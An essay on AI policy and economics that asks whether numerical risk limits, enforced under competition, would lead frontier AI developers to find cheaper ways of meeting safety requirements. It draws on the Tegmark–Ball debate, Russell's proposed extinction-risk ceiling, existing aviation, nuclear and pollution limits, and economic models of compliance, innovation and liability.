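# Does competition push AI developers to meet safety limits? Incentives, evidence and conditions

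## The claim, and what a numerical risk limit is

Governments control some dangerous technologies with numerical risk limits. A risk limit is a legal maximum on the estimated probability or frequency of a stated harm, such as the loss of an aircraft through a technical failure or a cancer caused by pollution. Some researchers and campaigners want risk limits for artificial intelligence too, above all for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Some of them also argue that once the state has set a limit, companies will compete to find the cheapest way of meeting it, so the competition that now pushes developers to move quickly will improve safety instead.

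Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, made the argument most plainly in a late 2025 debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* is the transcript. Tegmark's institute had just called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task, until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe. Ball objected that any legal definition of superintelligence would also catch useful systems. Tegmark replied that the law need not define it. Instead, he proposed that legislators name the harms society won't accept, such as lessons in making bioweapons or the overthrow of the government, and that each company have to satisfy independent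 experts that its system was unlikely enough to cause them.

The company would choose how to meet the limit. In Tegmark's account of aviation, the government wants to know how many hours a plane flies on average before something fails. The manufacturer can study how cracks form, drop an unreliable supplier or "switch to another alloy if that works better". A drug company that struggles to show that the lead in its new antibiotic is safe will try the recipe without lead. A reactor builder may choose any design, and whoever first meets the limit "gets the big bucks". Tegmark has since told a Canadian parliamentary committee much the same, according to openparliament.ca. He said that companies are responsible both for innovating and for proving that benefits outweigh harms.

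Tegmark gave the alloy example in reply to a point Ball had just made about aviation. Ball said the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not ask a manufacturer to prove that its plane will never crash, because nobody can prove a negative. It asks for positive statements about parts, for example that the turbine blades have a certain chemistry and conform to a certain technical standard. Some requirements also cover how information moves through a supplier's business and who there is responsible for risk. Tegmark agreed and argued that the requirements for parts are a means of meeting the overall numerical limit. Ball thought the practice was "considerably more complicated", since official guidelines without the force of law still steer companies towards some technologies and away from others.

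Regulators call the two kinds of rule at issue performance standards and design standards. A performance standard sets the result and leaves the method to the firm, such as a cap on the grams of carbon monoxide a car may emit per mile. A design standard prescribes the method or equipment, such as a requirement that every car carry a particular filter. Aviation uses both, so each debater was partly right. US rules do contain a number for catastrophic failures, one in a billion per flight hour. But a billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no programme of test flights could confirm that figure. Engineers have to calculate it from the failure rates of components, and those rates hold only for components that follow a fixed specification. A manufacturer may switch alloys, but it must produce the data on the new one.

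Ball's remark about proving a negative is a weaker objection, because a risk limit requires an estimate below a stated level, not proof that the harm can never happen. The company usually makes its case in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated use. The regulator then looks for flaws in it. Ball's stronger objection was that a safety case must rest on definite, testable statements, and a general-purpose model, which people use for everything from law to biology, offers few. He also expected politics to widen the scope of any such regime. He thought professions threatened by AI would use the regulator as a "cudgel", and that developers might have to prove a model causes no job losses.

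### Three claims that travel together

People who argue about competition and safety often slide between three statements, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others:

- Competition alone produces acceptable safety.
- Competition under a binding limit produces cheaper ways of meeting it.
- Firms will in fact meet the limit.

A limit is binding if it is stricter than what a company would choose on its own and the state enforces it well enough to change that choice. A limit that every company already meets, or that nobody checks, gives companies no reason to invent anything.

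Ball comes closest to believing that competition is enough. He doubted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI or Google would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the US government. If credible people agreed on a test for catastrophic behaviour, he said, the companies would probably run it without a law. But he does not rely on the market alone. He wants courts to punish reckless releases, and he expects formal standards to develop from experience over a decade or longer. He supported SB 53, a Californian law on catastrophic risks from frontier models. He also conceded that lawsuits cannot deal with the largest harms. If somebody used a model to start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, the victims could bankrupt OpenAI and still go mostly uncompensated. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it could not pay all the damages it might owe, so the threat of paying them deters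 it too little. The pandemic is also an externality, a harm to people outside the transaction that neither the model's seller nor its buyer pays for.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, rejects the idea that competition is enough to keep AI safe. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that he believes the heads of the main AI companies would each like to "disarm" but cannot do so alone, because rivals would overtake them and investors would remove them. *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* (Gardels) recounts a podcast in which Russell said that company staff admit they are hardly working on how to control more capable systems, because they have to get the next version out first. Much of this is a secondhand account of private conversations, and executives have an obvious motive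 to blame rivals for their own haste. Still, it shows that Russell's case for limits starts from the failure of unregulated competition. Nobody can fairly cite him or Tegmark in support of the view that the market will ensure safety by itself.

Tegmark claims that a binding limit makes safety cheaper, and his evidence in the debate was a comparison of budgets. By his rough figure, leading AI companies spend perhaps 1% on safety, while drug companies such as Novartis and Pfizer spend far more on clinical trials because a drug that passes first earns a fortune. He said that safety researchers in those drug companies are respected because they help to win the race. The comparison suggests that firms will spend what approval costs when they cannot sell without it, but it does not show that approval then becomes cheaper. Ball complained in the same exchange that clinical trials cost hugely more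 than they should. In his account, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built its system on the assumption that a disease is much the same in everyone, later science undermined that assumption, and the people who run trials now have an interest in keeping things as they are. If he is right, the fault lies with a rule that prescribes the method of proof, so the example is stronger evidence against design standards than against numerical limits.

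In written evidence to the US Senate (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023), Russell proposed that the state take a system off the market if it copies itself or breaks into other computers. He wrote that one effect would be that developers did more research on making their systems predictable and controllable. That is plausible, but he did not go further and claim that costs would fall.

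The advocates are less optimistic that firms will meet the limit than the economic argument suggests. Tegmark predicts a "golden age" of medical treatments and self-driving vehicles under his rules, because developers could show that these tools are safe. He thinks nobody could yet write a safety case for superintelligence, and he would be content to wait 20 years for one. Russell told the senators that providers must show that their systems meet the criteria, and added, "If that's not possible, so be it." So both men expect the limit to act as a ban on the most dangerous systems at first.

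A technology-forcing rule is a performance standard that no existing product can meet at an acceptable cost when it is set. The legislature sets it in the hope that industry will invent a way to comply. The usual example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which ordered cuts of about 90% in the main pollutants from new cars before the industry knew how to achieve them. Firms may find a way to comply, the product may disappear, or the legislature may relax the limit. Tegmark and Russell can accept the product disappearing, so their case for a limit still holds if firms fail to meet it. Anyone who supports a limit expecting to have safe superintelligence soon needs firms to meet it.

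### How existing limits are written

Risk limits differ in what they count, the unit they use and their legal force, as four well-known examples show. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a benchmark for damage to a reactor's core alongside its 1986 safety goals. The FAA explains its figure for aircraft in an advisory circular, *System Design and Analysis*. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508 grades electronic safety equipment, such as the system that shuts down a chemical plant in an emergency, into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applies a range of acceptable cancer risks to the clean-up of polluted sites under its National Contingency Plan of 1990.

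| Field | Harm and unit | Number | Source and legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Damage to the core, per reactor per year | 1 in 10,000 | NRC benchmark; guides decisions, not a legal maximum |
| Large aircraft | Each type of catastrophic failure, per flight hour | 1 in 1 billion | FAA circular; the accepted reading of a binding rule |
| Industrial safety systems in continuous use | Dangerous failure of the system, per hour | From under 1 in 100,000 (SIL 1) to under 1 in 100 million (SIL 4) | IEC 61508; voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it |
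| Carcinogens at polluted sites | Extra cancer risk, per exposed person over a lifetime | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1 million | EPA plan; binding regulation |

The nuclear row differs from what Tegmark told Ball in the debate, which was that US law requires a company to calculate a meltdown risk below one in 10,000 years before building a reactor. The number is right, but the NRC uses it as a benchmark, and its licensing rules rest largely on specific engineering requirements. A rule that forbade building any reactor with a higher calculated risk would be a risk limit in the full sense.

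What each limit means depends on its unit. At one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, the roughly 440 reactors running worldwide would have an accident about every 23 years. Core damage doesn't necessarily harm the public, because the containment building may hold the radioactive material in. The aircraft figure applies to each type of failure separately. The FAA derived it from past records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth caused by failures in the aircraft's systems. That gave a target of one per ten million flight hours for all system failures together. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, an admittedly arbitrary figure, and gave each a hundredth of the total. The cancer range limits the risk to each exposed person but not the number of cases, which also depends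 on how many people live near the site.

### Russell's ceiling for human extinction

Russell wants governments to do for AI what these agencies have done elsewhere. At a 2026 summit in New Delhi, he asked them to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. In an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, he explained the number he has offered for the worst consequence, extinction. If people accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, he reasoned, they should accept only a smaller chance of extinction, somewhere between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

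Russell's starting figure, a meltdown risk of one in ten million a year, is questionable. It is a thousand times stricter than the NRC's benchmark of one in 10,000 for core damage, and closer to what manufacturers calculate for their newest designs. If Russell had started from the benchmark and made it ten to a hundred times stricter, the step he described to Whitworth, his ceiling would be between one in 100,000 and one in a million a year.

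The size of that step is also a judgement, and it could easily be larger. Suppose a bad meltdown kills 8,000 people. Extinction would kill eight billion, a million times as many, so a ceiling lowered in proportion to deaths would be one in ten trillion a year, even without counting the generations who would never live. Russell's number is best read as an order of magnitude he finds reasonable, with nuclear practice as an illustration.

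His conclusion about present AI depends little on any of this, because the estimates of the danger are so high. Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. Spread evenly, that is about 1% a year, which is a million times the laxer end of Russell's range and a hundred times the NRC's benchmark for core damage. Ball, a sceptic, gave 0.01% when the host of the debate pressed him. According to The Cognitive Revolution, he later wrote that he had made the figure up on the spot because he does not take the concept seriously. Even spread over a century, it is one in a million a year, a hundred times Russell's laxer ceiling. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observed that hardly anyone would board a plane whose maker's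 head of safety gave one-in-ten odds of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft.

All of these are personal judgements, but a limit needs an estimate that a regulator can check. Someone must also be responsible for meeting the limit. The nuclear benchmark applies to each reactor, but humanity can go extinct only once, so a ceiling for the whole world has to be divided among developers. If ten developers each ran a risk of one in 100 million, their combined risk would be about one in ten million.

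Russell does not treat the number as a rule that inspectors could apply now. In January 2026 he told Handelsblatt (2026), a German business newspaper, that the acceptable level of extinction risk was probably "zero", which no safety case could demonstrate. He added that "safe" is easy to define for an aircraft, which should stay in the air until somebody wants it to land, but hard to define for a technology with countless uses. In his 2023 testimony he had already admitted that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence. For now he proposes a list of behavioural red lines, things that an AI system must never do: replicate itself without human permission, pass itself off as a human, or advise terrorists on biological weapons. These are performance standards, since they leave the method to the developer, but they prohibit specific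 acts and do not measure the probability of extinction. Russell told the Senate that basic requirements of this kind were necessary but not sufficient, because a system could satisfy all of them and still be capable of harm.

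## Economic theory: why a binding limit rewards cheaper safe designs

The expectation that companies will look for the cheapest way to meet a risk limit comes from a simple economic argument. Suppose a firm can reduce its product's risk, r, but each further reduction costs more than the last. With no rule, the firm stops when another dollar spent on safety would return less than a dollar. If the state sets a limit, R, below the level of risk the firm would have chosen, the firm must spend more to keep r ≤ R. Reducing risk below R would cost more than it earned, so the firm stops at R and pays C₀ a year, the cost of meeting the limit with its existing designs. *Dynamic incentives by environmental policy instruments* (Requate, 2005), a survey of the theory, counts this cost as forgone profit, which includes lost sales as well as spending on equipment.

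A new design that meets the same limit for a smaller sum, C₁, saves the difference every year. If research costs K and succeeds with probability p, it pays when

p × (C₀ − C₁) ÷ i > K

Here i is the discount rate, the yearly return the firm could earn by investing its money elsewhere. Dividing a saving that recurs every year by i gives its total value today.

Suppose a firm spends $40m a year on compliance, and a new design would cut that to $25m. The research needed costs $60m and has a 50% chance of success. At a 10% discount rate, a permanent saving of $15m a year is worth $150m today. A 50% chance of that saving is worth $75m, which is more than the research costs, so the firm invests. If the design took three years to arrive, the expected value would fall to $56m and the firm would abandon the project.

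### Cheaper ways out

The $15m saving assumes that the firm would otherwise pay $40m to comply, but breaking the rule may be cheaper. Suppose the expected penalty is X a year, meaning the fine multiplied by the chance that inspectors catch the firm. If X is below $40m, a successful design saves only X minus $25m. Half of that, divided by 10%, exceeds the $60m cost of research only if X is above $37m. Below that, the firm does no research and breaks the rule. Between $37m and $40m, it tries the research, complies if it works and breaks the rule if it fails. Above $40m, it complies whether or not the research works.

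If inspectors have a one-in-ten chance of catching a violation each year, an expected penalty of $37m requires a fine of $370m. A judgment-proof firm lacks the assets to pay that fine, so raising it further would not change the firm's decision.

Guo, Parlane and Ryan (2025), in *Regulatory Compliance in the Automobile Industry*, built a fuller model in which two carmakers invest in research, learn whether it worked and then decide whether to switch on a device that fakes the test results. They found that cheating substitutes for research, so a firm that expects to cheat invests less. They also found that when firms cheat some of the time, tougher enforcement reduces cheating but may also reduce invention. In that case, a higher expected penalty makes both firms cheat less after failed research, which raises their profits after a failure and gives them less reason to spend money on avoiding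 one.

A firm can also withdraw the product. If the product earns $30m a year before safety costs, it is not worth selling at a compliance cost of $40m. A successful new design would let the firm sell it at a profit of only $5m a year, which is too little to justify the research. The research is worthwhile only if the product earns at least $37m a year before safety costs. A technology-forcing rule can be a strong incentive because a firm that fails to invent a compliant design loses the whole product. If the product would earn $200m a year and the new design costs $25m, success is worth $175m a year, and a 50% chance of it is worth $875m today. The fortune that Tegmark expects the first compliant company to make therefore depends on its having a product that people badly want.

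The firm may also expect the rule to be repealed. A 10% chance of repeal each year has roughly the same effect as discounting future savings at 20%. The expected gain falls from $75m to $37.5m, which is less than the $60m cost of the research, so the firm stops the research. In this example, any repeal risk above 2.5% a year would stop it. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, Porter and van der Linde (1995) recommended that regulators promise to keep a standard in place for about five years. Five years of savings would justify only $28m of research here. The firm would need to count on the rule lasting about 17 years to recover $60m, although cheaper research or a bigger saving would shorten that considerably.

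Firms can also lobby for repeal, which would save this firm the full $40m a year, worth $400m today. A lobbying campaign that costs as much as the research is therefore a better investment if it has more than a 19% chance of success. In *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*, a review for policymakers, Hart (2018) concluded that firms are more likely to innovate when they don't expect courts or legislators to rescue them from a rule. Hart was less worried that firms would move abroad. Multinationals often design for the strictest market because they expect other countries to follow, and researchers have documented more races to the top than to the bottom.

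### Limits, prescribed designs, taxes and permits

Besides setting a numerical limit, the state could make firms reduce risk by prescribing a design, taxing each unit of risk, or issuing tradable permits for a fixed total of risk. To compare these, suppose that a product starts with 100 units of risk. Removing q units costs 0.016q² million dollars a year with the old design and 0.01q² million with the new one. Meeting a limit of 50 units then costs $40m a year with the old design and $25m with the new, as before. With the old design, the last unit removed costs $1.6m, so a tax of $1.6m per unit would lead a firm using that design to choose the same 50 units.

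| Rule | Yearly gain to a firm from adopting the new design | The firm's risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Design standard that prescribes the old design | None | 50 units |
| Fixed limit of 50 units | $15m | 50 units |
| Tax of $1.6m per unit | $24m | 20 units |
| Tradable permits, first firm to adopt | $24m | 20 units |
| Tradable permits, last firm to adopt | $9.4m | 50 units |

The design standard does worst because it can prohibit a firm from using a better idea. Porter and van der Linde wrote that treating one technology as the best "almost guarantees that innovation will not occur", though they accepted that extremely hazardous pollution may sometimes call for a prescribed remedy. In practice, a numerical limit can work much like a design standard. Jaffe and Palmer observed in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997) that US pollution rules rarely require a particular technology.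 But regulators often base the limit on what one technology can do, and firms that install it get their permits more easily. Ball had made a similar complaint about official guidelines.

A fixed limit rewards a firm for meeting it cheaply but gives it no reason to reduce risk further. With the new design, removing another unit of risk costs $1m instead of $1.6m, but a firm under a limit stays at 50 units and keeps the $15m. Under a tax, each remaining unit of risk still costs the firm $1.6m, so it cuts risk to 20 units. For this reason, Porter and van der Linde preferred taxes and permits to fixed emission levels, which they thought tend to preserve the status quo until the next rule.

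Downing and White (1986) and Milliman and Prince (1989) ranked rules by how much an industry saves under each when it adopts a cleaner technology. According to Requate, Milliman and Prince put auctioned permits first, then taxes and subsidies, with free permits and emission standards last. The savings in the example follow the same order. If every firm adopts the new design, the price of a permit falls from $1.6m to $1m, and the total bill for a firm that buys all its permits at auction falls from $120m to $75m. The firm saves $45m, compared with $24m under the tax and $15m under free permits or a limit.

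Later economists rejected this reasoning, and Requate explains why. Most of the $45m comes from cheaper permits, which benefit a firm whether or not it adopts the design. Once all its rivals have adopted, the last firm would gain only $9.4m by adopting too, less than under a simple limit. It makes no difference whether firms bought their permits or got them free, because a permit has the same resale value either way. Requate and Unold worked out how many firms would adopt, and found that taxes gave the strongest incentive, while either permits or standards could give the weakest, depending on the costs. But a tax can also lead too many firms to buy expensive equipment, so they did not conclude that taxes are always best.

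Under a limit, adoption also tends to be all or nothing. A better design saves more when the limit is tighter, so similar firms will all adopt it once the limit falls below a certain threshold, and none will before then. In the example, research pays at a limit of 50 units but not at 56, where the saving falls to $11.6m a year. A regulator who doesn't know the industry's costs can easily set the limit on the wrong side of that threshold. Marin (1991), in *Firm incentives to promote technological change in pollution control*, pointed out that regulators typically choose targets fairly arbitrarily because they don't know these costs.

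For rare catastrophes, a limit still has practical advantages that these models leave out. To set a tax, a regulator must estimate how much risk a firm is taking, whereas to enforce a limit it need only judge whether the risk exceeds the limit. A tax also allows a firm to take any risk it can pay for. That may be acceptable for sulphur dioxide, but advocates of limits on AI are concerned with harms that they think nobody should be free to risk at any price.

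### When success tightens the rule

A regulator who sees a cheaper design may decide that the industry can now afford a stricter limit. Economists call this kind of tightening ratcheting. Suppose the regulator tightens the limit until the firm again spends $40m a year. The public benefits, because with the new design that money reduces risk to about 37 units instead of 50. But the firm has spent $60m on research and saves nothing. If it expects this, it won't do the research, or will keep quiet about the results.

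In a model by Laffont and Tirole, which Requate surveyed, a single inventor might discover a technology that causes no pollution. If the government sets the price of pollution permits after the research is finished, it can lower that price until the inventor earns nothing, so no rational inventor would start the research. Laffont and Tirole suggested that the government promise in advance to buy the invention at an agreed price. Requate's own analysis favoured announcing two tax rates before the research begins, one that applies if it succeeds and another if it fails.

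The same idea can improve a numerical limit. Tightening the limit in response to a firm's own success can discourage research, but lowering it on dates fixed in advance encourages research, because each reduction raises the cost of the old design more than that of the new one. If the firm in the example knows that the limit will drop from 50 units to 25, the new design will save it about $34m a year after the change instead of $15m. The schedule also gives the firm a reason to prepare for risks below today's limit, which a fixed limit does not. However, the regulator must keep to the timetable even if someone finds an unexpectedly cheap solution, and few governments can bind their successors.

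Firms can also exploit the opposite weakness. If they never develop the technology, the regulator may relax the limit to avoid shutting down an industry, so firms that expect this have a reason not to develop it. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) discusses a model by Yao (1988) in which an industry chooses its research jointly and the regulator doesn't know what it is capable of inventing. The industry invests too little. A regulator can't easily tell whether an industry is unable to comply or prefers not to find out how.

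### Can a limit pay for itself?

So far the limit has only made firms worse off. Even after the research succeeds, the rule costs the firm in the example $25m a year. In 1991 Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, challenged the assumption that rules only add to firms' costs, and he and Claas van der Linde developed the argument in a 1995 article. They held that well-designed environmental rules can trigger inventions that repay part of the cost of compliance, or more than all of it. They called these gains "innovation offsets".

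Jaffe and Palmer noticed that people were using "the Porter hypothesis" for at least three different claims:

- The weak form holds that regulation stimulates certain kinds of innovation, because firms look for cheaper ways to meet the new constraint.
- In the narrow form, only some types of regulation have this effect, above all rules that fix outcomes and leave the process open.
- The strong form adds that firms normally overlook profitable ideas, and that the shock of a new rule can lead them to inventions that increase their profits.

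The worked example illustrates the weak form, and the comparison between fixed limits and prescribed designs supports the narrow form. Neither implies that firms gain. As Jaffe and Palmer reasoned, a firm that already makes as much profit as it can will not make more when the state takes away some of its options, because any design it adopts under the rule was available to it before.

The strong form therefore holds only if firms miss profitable opportunities. Porter and van der Linde thought this was normal, since managers have limited attention and poor information, and department heads don't always share the company's interests. Their best evidence came from a voluntary programme in which the US Environmental Protection Agency advised companies on lighting. Nearly 80% of the resulting projects paid for themselves within two years, yet the companies had not done them before. They also cited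 a study of 29 chemical plants that identified 181 measures to reduce waste, of which only one increased net costs. But that study examined measures the plants had chosen to take, so it left out most unprofitable ideas. Its respondents also cited the cost of waste disposal more often than regulation as their reason for acting.

Palmer, Oates and Portney replied in the same journal with *Tightening Environmental Standards* (1995). They accepted that offsets occur but considered them special cases, tiny compared with the cost of controls. The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* reports their figures for 1992: the United States spent $102bn on pollution control, and estimated offsets were less than $2bn. Porter and van der Linde objected to such cost estimates in general, because companies report the costs themselves and the savings from a redesigned process are hard to separate out.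 They also blamed existing US rules for suppressing innovation. These objections are reasonable, but even if the true offsets were ten times the estimate, they would cover only about a fifth of the cost.

In theory, the critics have the stronger argument on whether regulation is free, and empirical tests of the hypothesis have given mixed results. But the critics do not dispute the weak form. Oates, Palmer and Portney themselves showed in 1993, in a model of a competitive industry, that a higher pollution tax gives firms more reason to adopt better controls. Advocates of a risk limit need only the weak and narrow forms, and they weaken their case if they promise that safety will cost companies nothing.

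The strong form also applies less well when the harm is a rare disaster. Porter and van der Linde expected offsets mainly because pollution wastes materials a firm has paid for, such as a solvent that a factory releases. A one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe is not an expense the developer is already paying. Research that reduces this risk may also make a product more reliable and so easier to sell, but that isn't guaranteed.

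### What rivals add

The inequality at the start of this section has no term for competitors, so a monopolist with the same costs would calculate the same $75m and do the same research. The limit makes the cheap design valuable, while competition affects how many firms search for one and how much of the saving the finder keeps.

Having more firms raises the chance that at least one finds the design. If five firms each had an independent 50% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 97%. But five research programmes cost $300m, and the attempts are rarely independent, since firms hire from the same universities and read the same papers. Each firm's reward also depends on whether rivals can copy the design. If they can copy it immediately and for free, all the firms save $15m, price competition passes most of the saving on to customers, and only the inventor has paid for the research.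 Each firm would therefore rather wait for another to develop the design.

Licensing reverses this. An inventor with a secure patent and nine rivals could charge each of them almost $15m a year. With its own saving, it would gain nearly $150m a year, ten times what it would gain from using the design without licensing it. The inventor need not be in the regulated industry. Requate cites a study by Lanjouw and Mody which found that makers of machinery developed 81% of inventions for cleaning up air emissions but used only 5%. Such specialists have no harmful product of their own to protect, and they profit from selling safer technology to others. But the possibility of imitation limits their fees. If a firm could make an inferior copy that saved it $10m a year, it would pay at most $5m a year for the original. Patents also have the usual drawback that a monopolist may charge too much, which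 leaves some firms with the old design.

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and innovation*, found in data on many industries that innovation first rises and then falls as competition gets stronger (an inverted U). In their model, firms that are level with each other innovate more as competition increases, because they earn little while they remain level and much more if they get ahead. Firms that have fallen behind innovate less, because stronger competition reduces the profit they would make by catching up. Hart gives farming and furniture-making as examples of industries with too much competition, where firms have little money for research and rivals quickly copy the results. At the other extreme, electric utilities have money for research but little pressure to spend it.

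The inverted U describes innovation in general, not safety. Without a limit, a company that wants to escape its rivals will improve whatever customers pay for, which may be speed or price. A binding limit makes the cost of safety part of the cost of every product, so reducing that cost becomes another way to get ahead. Firms still divide their research between safety and everything else, and Jaffe and Palmer mention Schmalensee's warning that research on compliance will probably displace other work that could have earned more.

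Competition can also lead firms to reveal solutions they would otherwise hide. A firm that is better than its competitors at meeting a rule may want the rule tightened, because a stricter rule would hurt them more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Puller included it in a model in which a regulator announces a standard, firms invest in research, the regulator sees the results and revises the standard, and the firms then compete for customers. A single firm holds back because it fears ratcheting. When there are several firms, each has a reason to show what it can do before the others, since a stricter standard would then give it an advantage, and this incentive can outweigh the fear of ratcheting. Puller found that a regulator who is free to revise the standard may even obtain more clean technology than one who has promised not to.

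One of Puller's formulas shows how large the advantage must be when two firms make the same product, choose how much to sell, and face demand that falls linearly with price. If one firm's unit cost is c₁ and its rival's is c₂, the first firm's profit is proportional to (a − 2c₁ + c₂)², where a measures the strength of demand. A stricter rule therefore increases that firm's profit only if it adds more than twice as much to the rival's unit cost as to its own. For example, a rule that adds $5 to the firm's unit cost must add more than $10 to the rival's to be worth lobbying for.

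Puller's clearest example is Whirlpool, which invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stronger energy rules. A vice-president of its competitor Maytag complained that Whirlpool saw regulation as a competitive weapon. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019) develops this idea in a formal model of when companies seek stricter standards for their own products, and argues that companies get those standards by choosing which scientific information to give the regulator. People also accuse AI companies that ask for regulation of seeing it as a competitive weapon.

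A firm can act out of self-interest and still give regulators accurate information. If Whirlpool can build an efficient refrigerator, regulators learn that others could too. But the leading firm may steer the rule towards whatever its rivals find hardest, which may have little to do with the harm. Puller notes that when the US Department of Energy set refrigerator standards in 1998, it worried that matching them to the most efficient manufacturer would raise antitrust concerns. Driving out weaker firms would also remove the competition that revealed the solution.

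### The conditions

Hart lists twelve conditions that make firms more likely to answer environmental regulation with innovation, and warns that no combination of them ensures it. Many have a counterpart in the model above. Hart could largely take for granted that inspectors are able to measure a pollutant. Nobody can take that for granted with the probability of a rare disaster, so measurement has to be a separate condition. The argument that competition under a risk limit will produce cheaper safety requires the following:

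1. The limit is stricter than what firms would choose without it, by enough to repay the research.
2. Regulators can tell with reasonable confidence whether a design meets the limit, including a design unlike any they have seen before.
3. Breaking the rule costs a firm more than complying with it, after allowing for the chance that nobody notices and for what the firm could actually pay.
4. Firms expect the limit to outlast the research by many years, and do not expect lobbying or a move abroad to free them from it.
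5. A cheaper compliant design is within reach of research, and the product is valuable enough for firms to look for it instead of withdrawing.
6. The rule fixes the level of risk and accepts any method of achieving it, in practice as well as on paper.
7. A firm that reveals a cheap solution does not lose the benefit through an unexpected tightening of the rule.
8. The inventor keeps enough of the saving, through its own lower costs or through licences, while other firms can still obtain the design.
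9. Several capable firms compete under the same limit, and they have money to spare for research.

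## Economic theory: which safety pays for itself when there is no limit

Even without a limit, a company will spend money on safety when it returns more than it costs. Some of the return comes from customers, who pay more for a safer product or leave after a bad experience. The rest comes from avoiding losses such as refunds, repairs and court awards. Suppose a firm sells an AI tool that organises its clients' files and sometimes deletes them. A client notices within days, knows which product did it and demands compensation. If these mistakes cost the firm $50m a year in payouts and lost contracts, a fix that halves them saves $25m a year, so the firm will pay $10m for it. Competition strengthens this incentive because unhappy clients can switch to a rival.

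The market encourages safety without a limit when the customer can see the fault, the firm bears the loss, and the harm comes soon and is easy to trace. Much of what engineers call reliability meets all three conditions, but the harms that most worry advocates of a risk limit, such as an engineered pandemic, may not meet any of them.

### Strangers and uninformed buyers

Suppose a safeguard costs $10m a year and prevents $40m of harm, $5m of it to the firm's customers and $35m to strangers whom criminals defraud with the firm's product. The safeguard is worth having, but customers will pay at most $5m for it, because the rest of the harm is an externality. A monopolist could cover the other $5m out of its profits if its managers wanted to. A firm with thin margins would have to raise its prices and would lose sales to a rival without the safeguard. Competition therefore works against safety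 here, although it helped in the case of the deleted files. Better information would change little, because customers who fully understood the danger would still gain only $5m from the safeguard, and those who use the product for fraud would pay more for one without it.

Developers have less reason to invent safer technology when rivals can copy it, whether or not there is a safety limit. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) expects this to hold back alignment tools, which are software that detects and constrains dangerous behaviour in AI systems.

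Even when customers bear the harm, they will pay for safety only if they can recognise it. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained what happens when they can't. The owner of a used car knows whether it is good or a "lemon", but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale, so all the cars fetch the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and don't sell. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and owners of middling cars withdraw theirs too.

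In Akerlof's numerical example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth less than 1 to them will sell. The average car on sale is then worth 0.5 to an owner and 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1 for it. At every other price, too, the average car on sale is worth less to buyers than the price, so no cars are sold.

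Safety can suffer in the same way if buyers judge each firm by the whole industry's record. Suppose each of ten equal firms could make its product safer for $10 a unit, and buyers would value the improvement at $30. If buyers see only the industry average, one firm's improvement raises what they will pay for any firm's product by about $3. The firm would spend $10 a unit to earn $3, so it doesn't make the improvement. In Akerlof's terms, the returns to good quality go mainly to the group of sellers rather than to the seller who provided it.

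Sellers can get round this by offering guarantees, and Akerlof pointed out that anyone able to identify and vouch for good cars can make a profit. Guarantees work less well for rare disasters. A used-car buyer finds out within months whether the car is a lemon, but no customer can learn from experience whether an AI model has a 1% or a 0.5% chance of contributing to a catastrophe. The developer often doesn't know either. Shared ignorance does less damage in Akerlof's model, because trade continues as long as buyer and seller make the same estimate of each car's quality. But a developer still earns nothing from an improvement neither side can measure. A guarantee is also worth no more than the seller could pay.

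### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

Suppose a firm with $20bn of assets has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would do $100bn of damage to other people. A safety measure that costs $300m would cut the chance to 0.5%. That would reduce the expected damage by $500m (0.5% of $100bn), so the measure is worth more to society than it costs. But the firm cannot lose more than its $20bn, so the measure would reduce its own expected loss by only $100m (0.5% of $20bn), and it declines to spend the $300m.

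Shavell (1986) modelled such cases in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. He noted that a person with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. In his model, a party with very few assets takes no care, and care then rises with wealth. The firm in the example would need $60bn in assets for the measure to pay for itself.

The same cap on losses also encourages firms to start dangerous projects. Without the measure, the firm's product causes $1bn of expected damage, but the firm counts only $200m of it. The firm will therefore launch the product if doing so earns $300m, even though the public would be better off without it. Shavell's own example is an electricity company with $100m of assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

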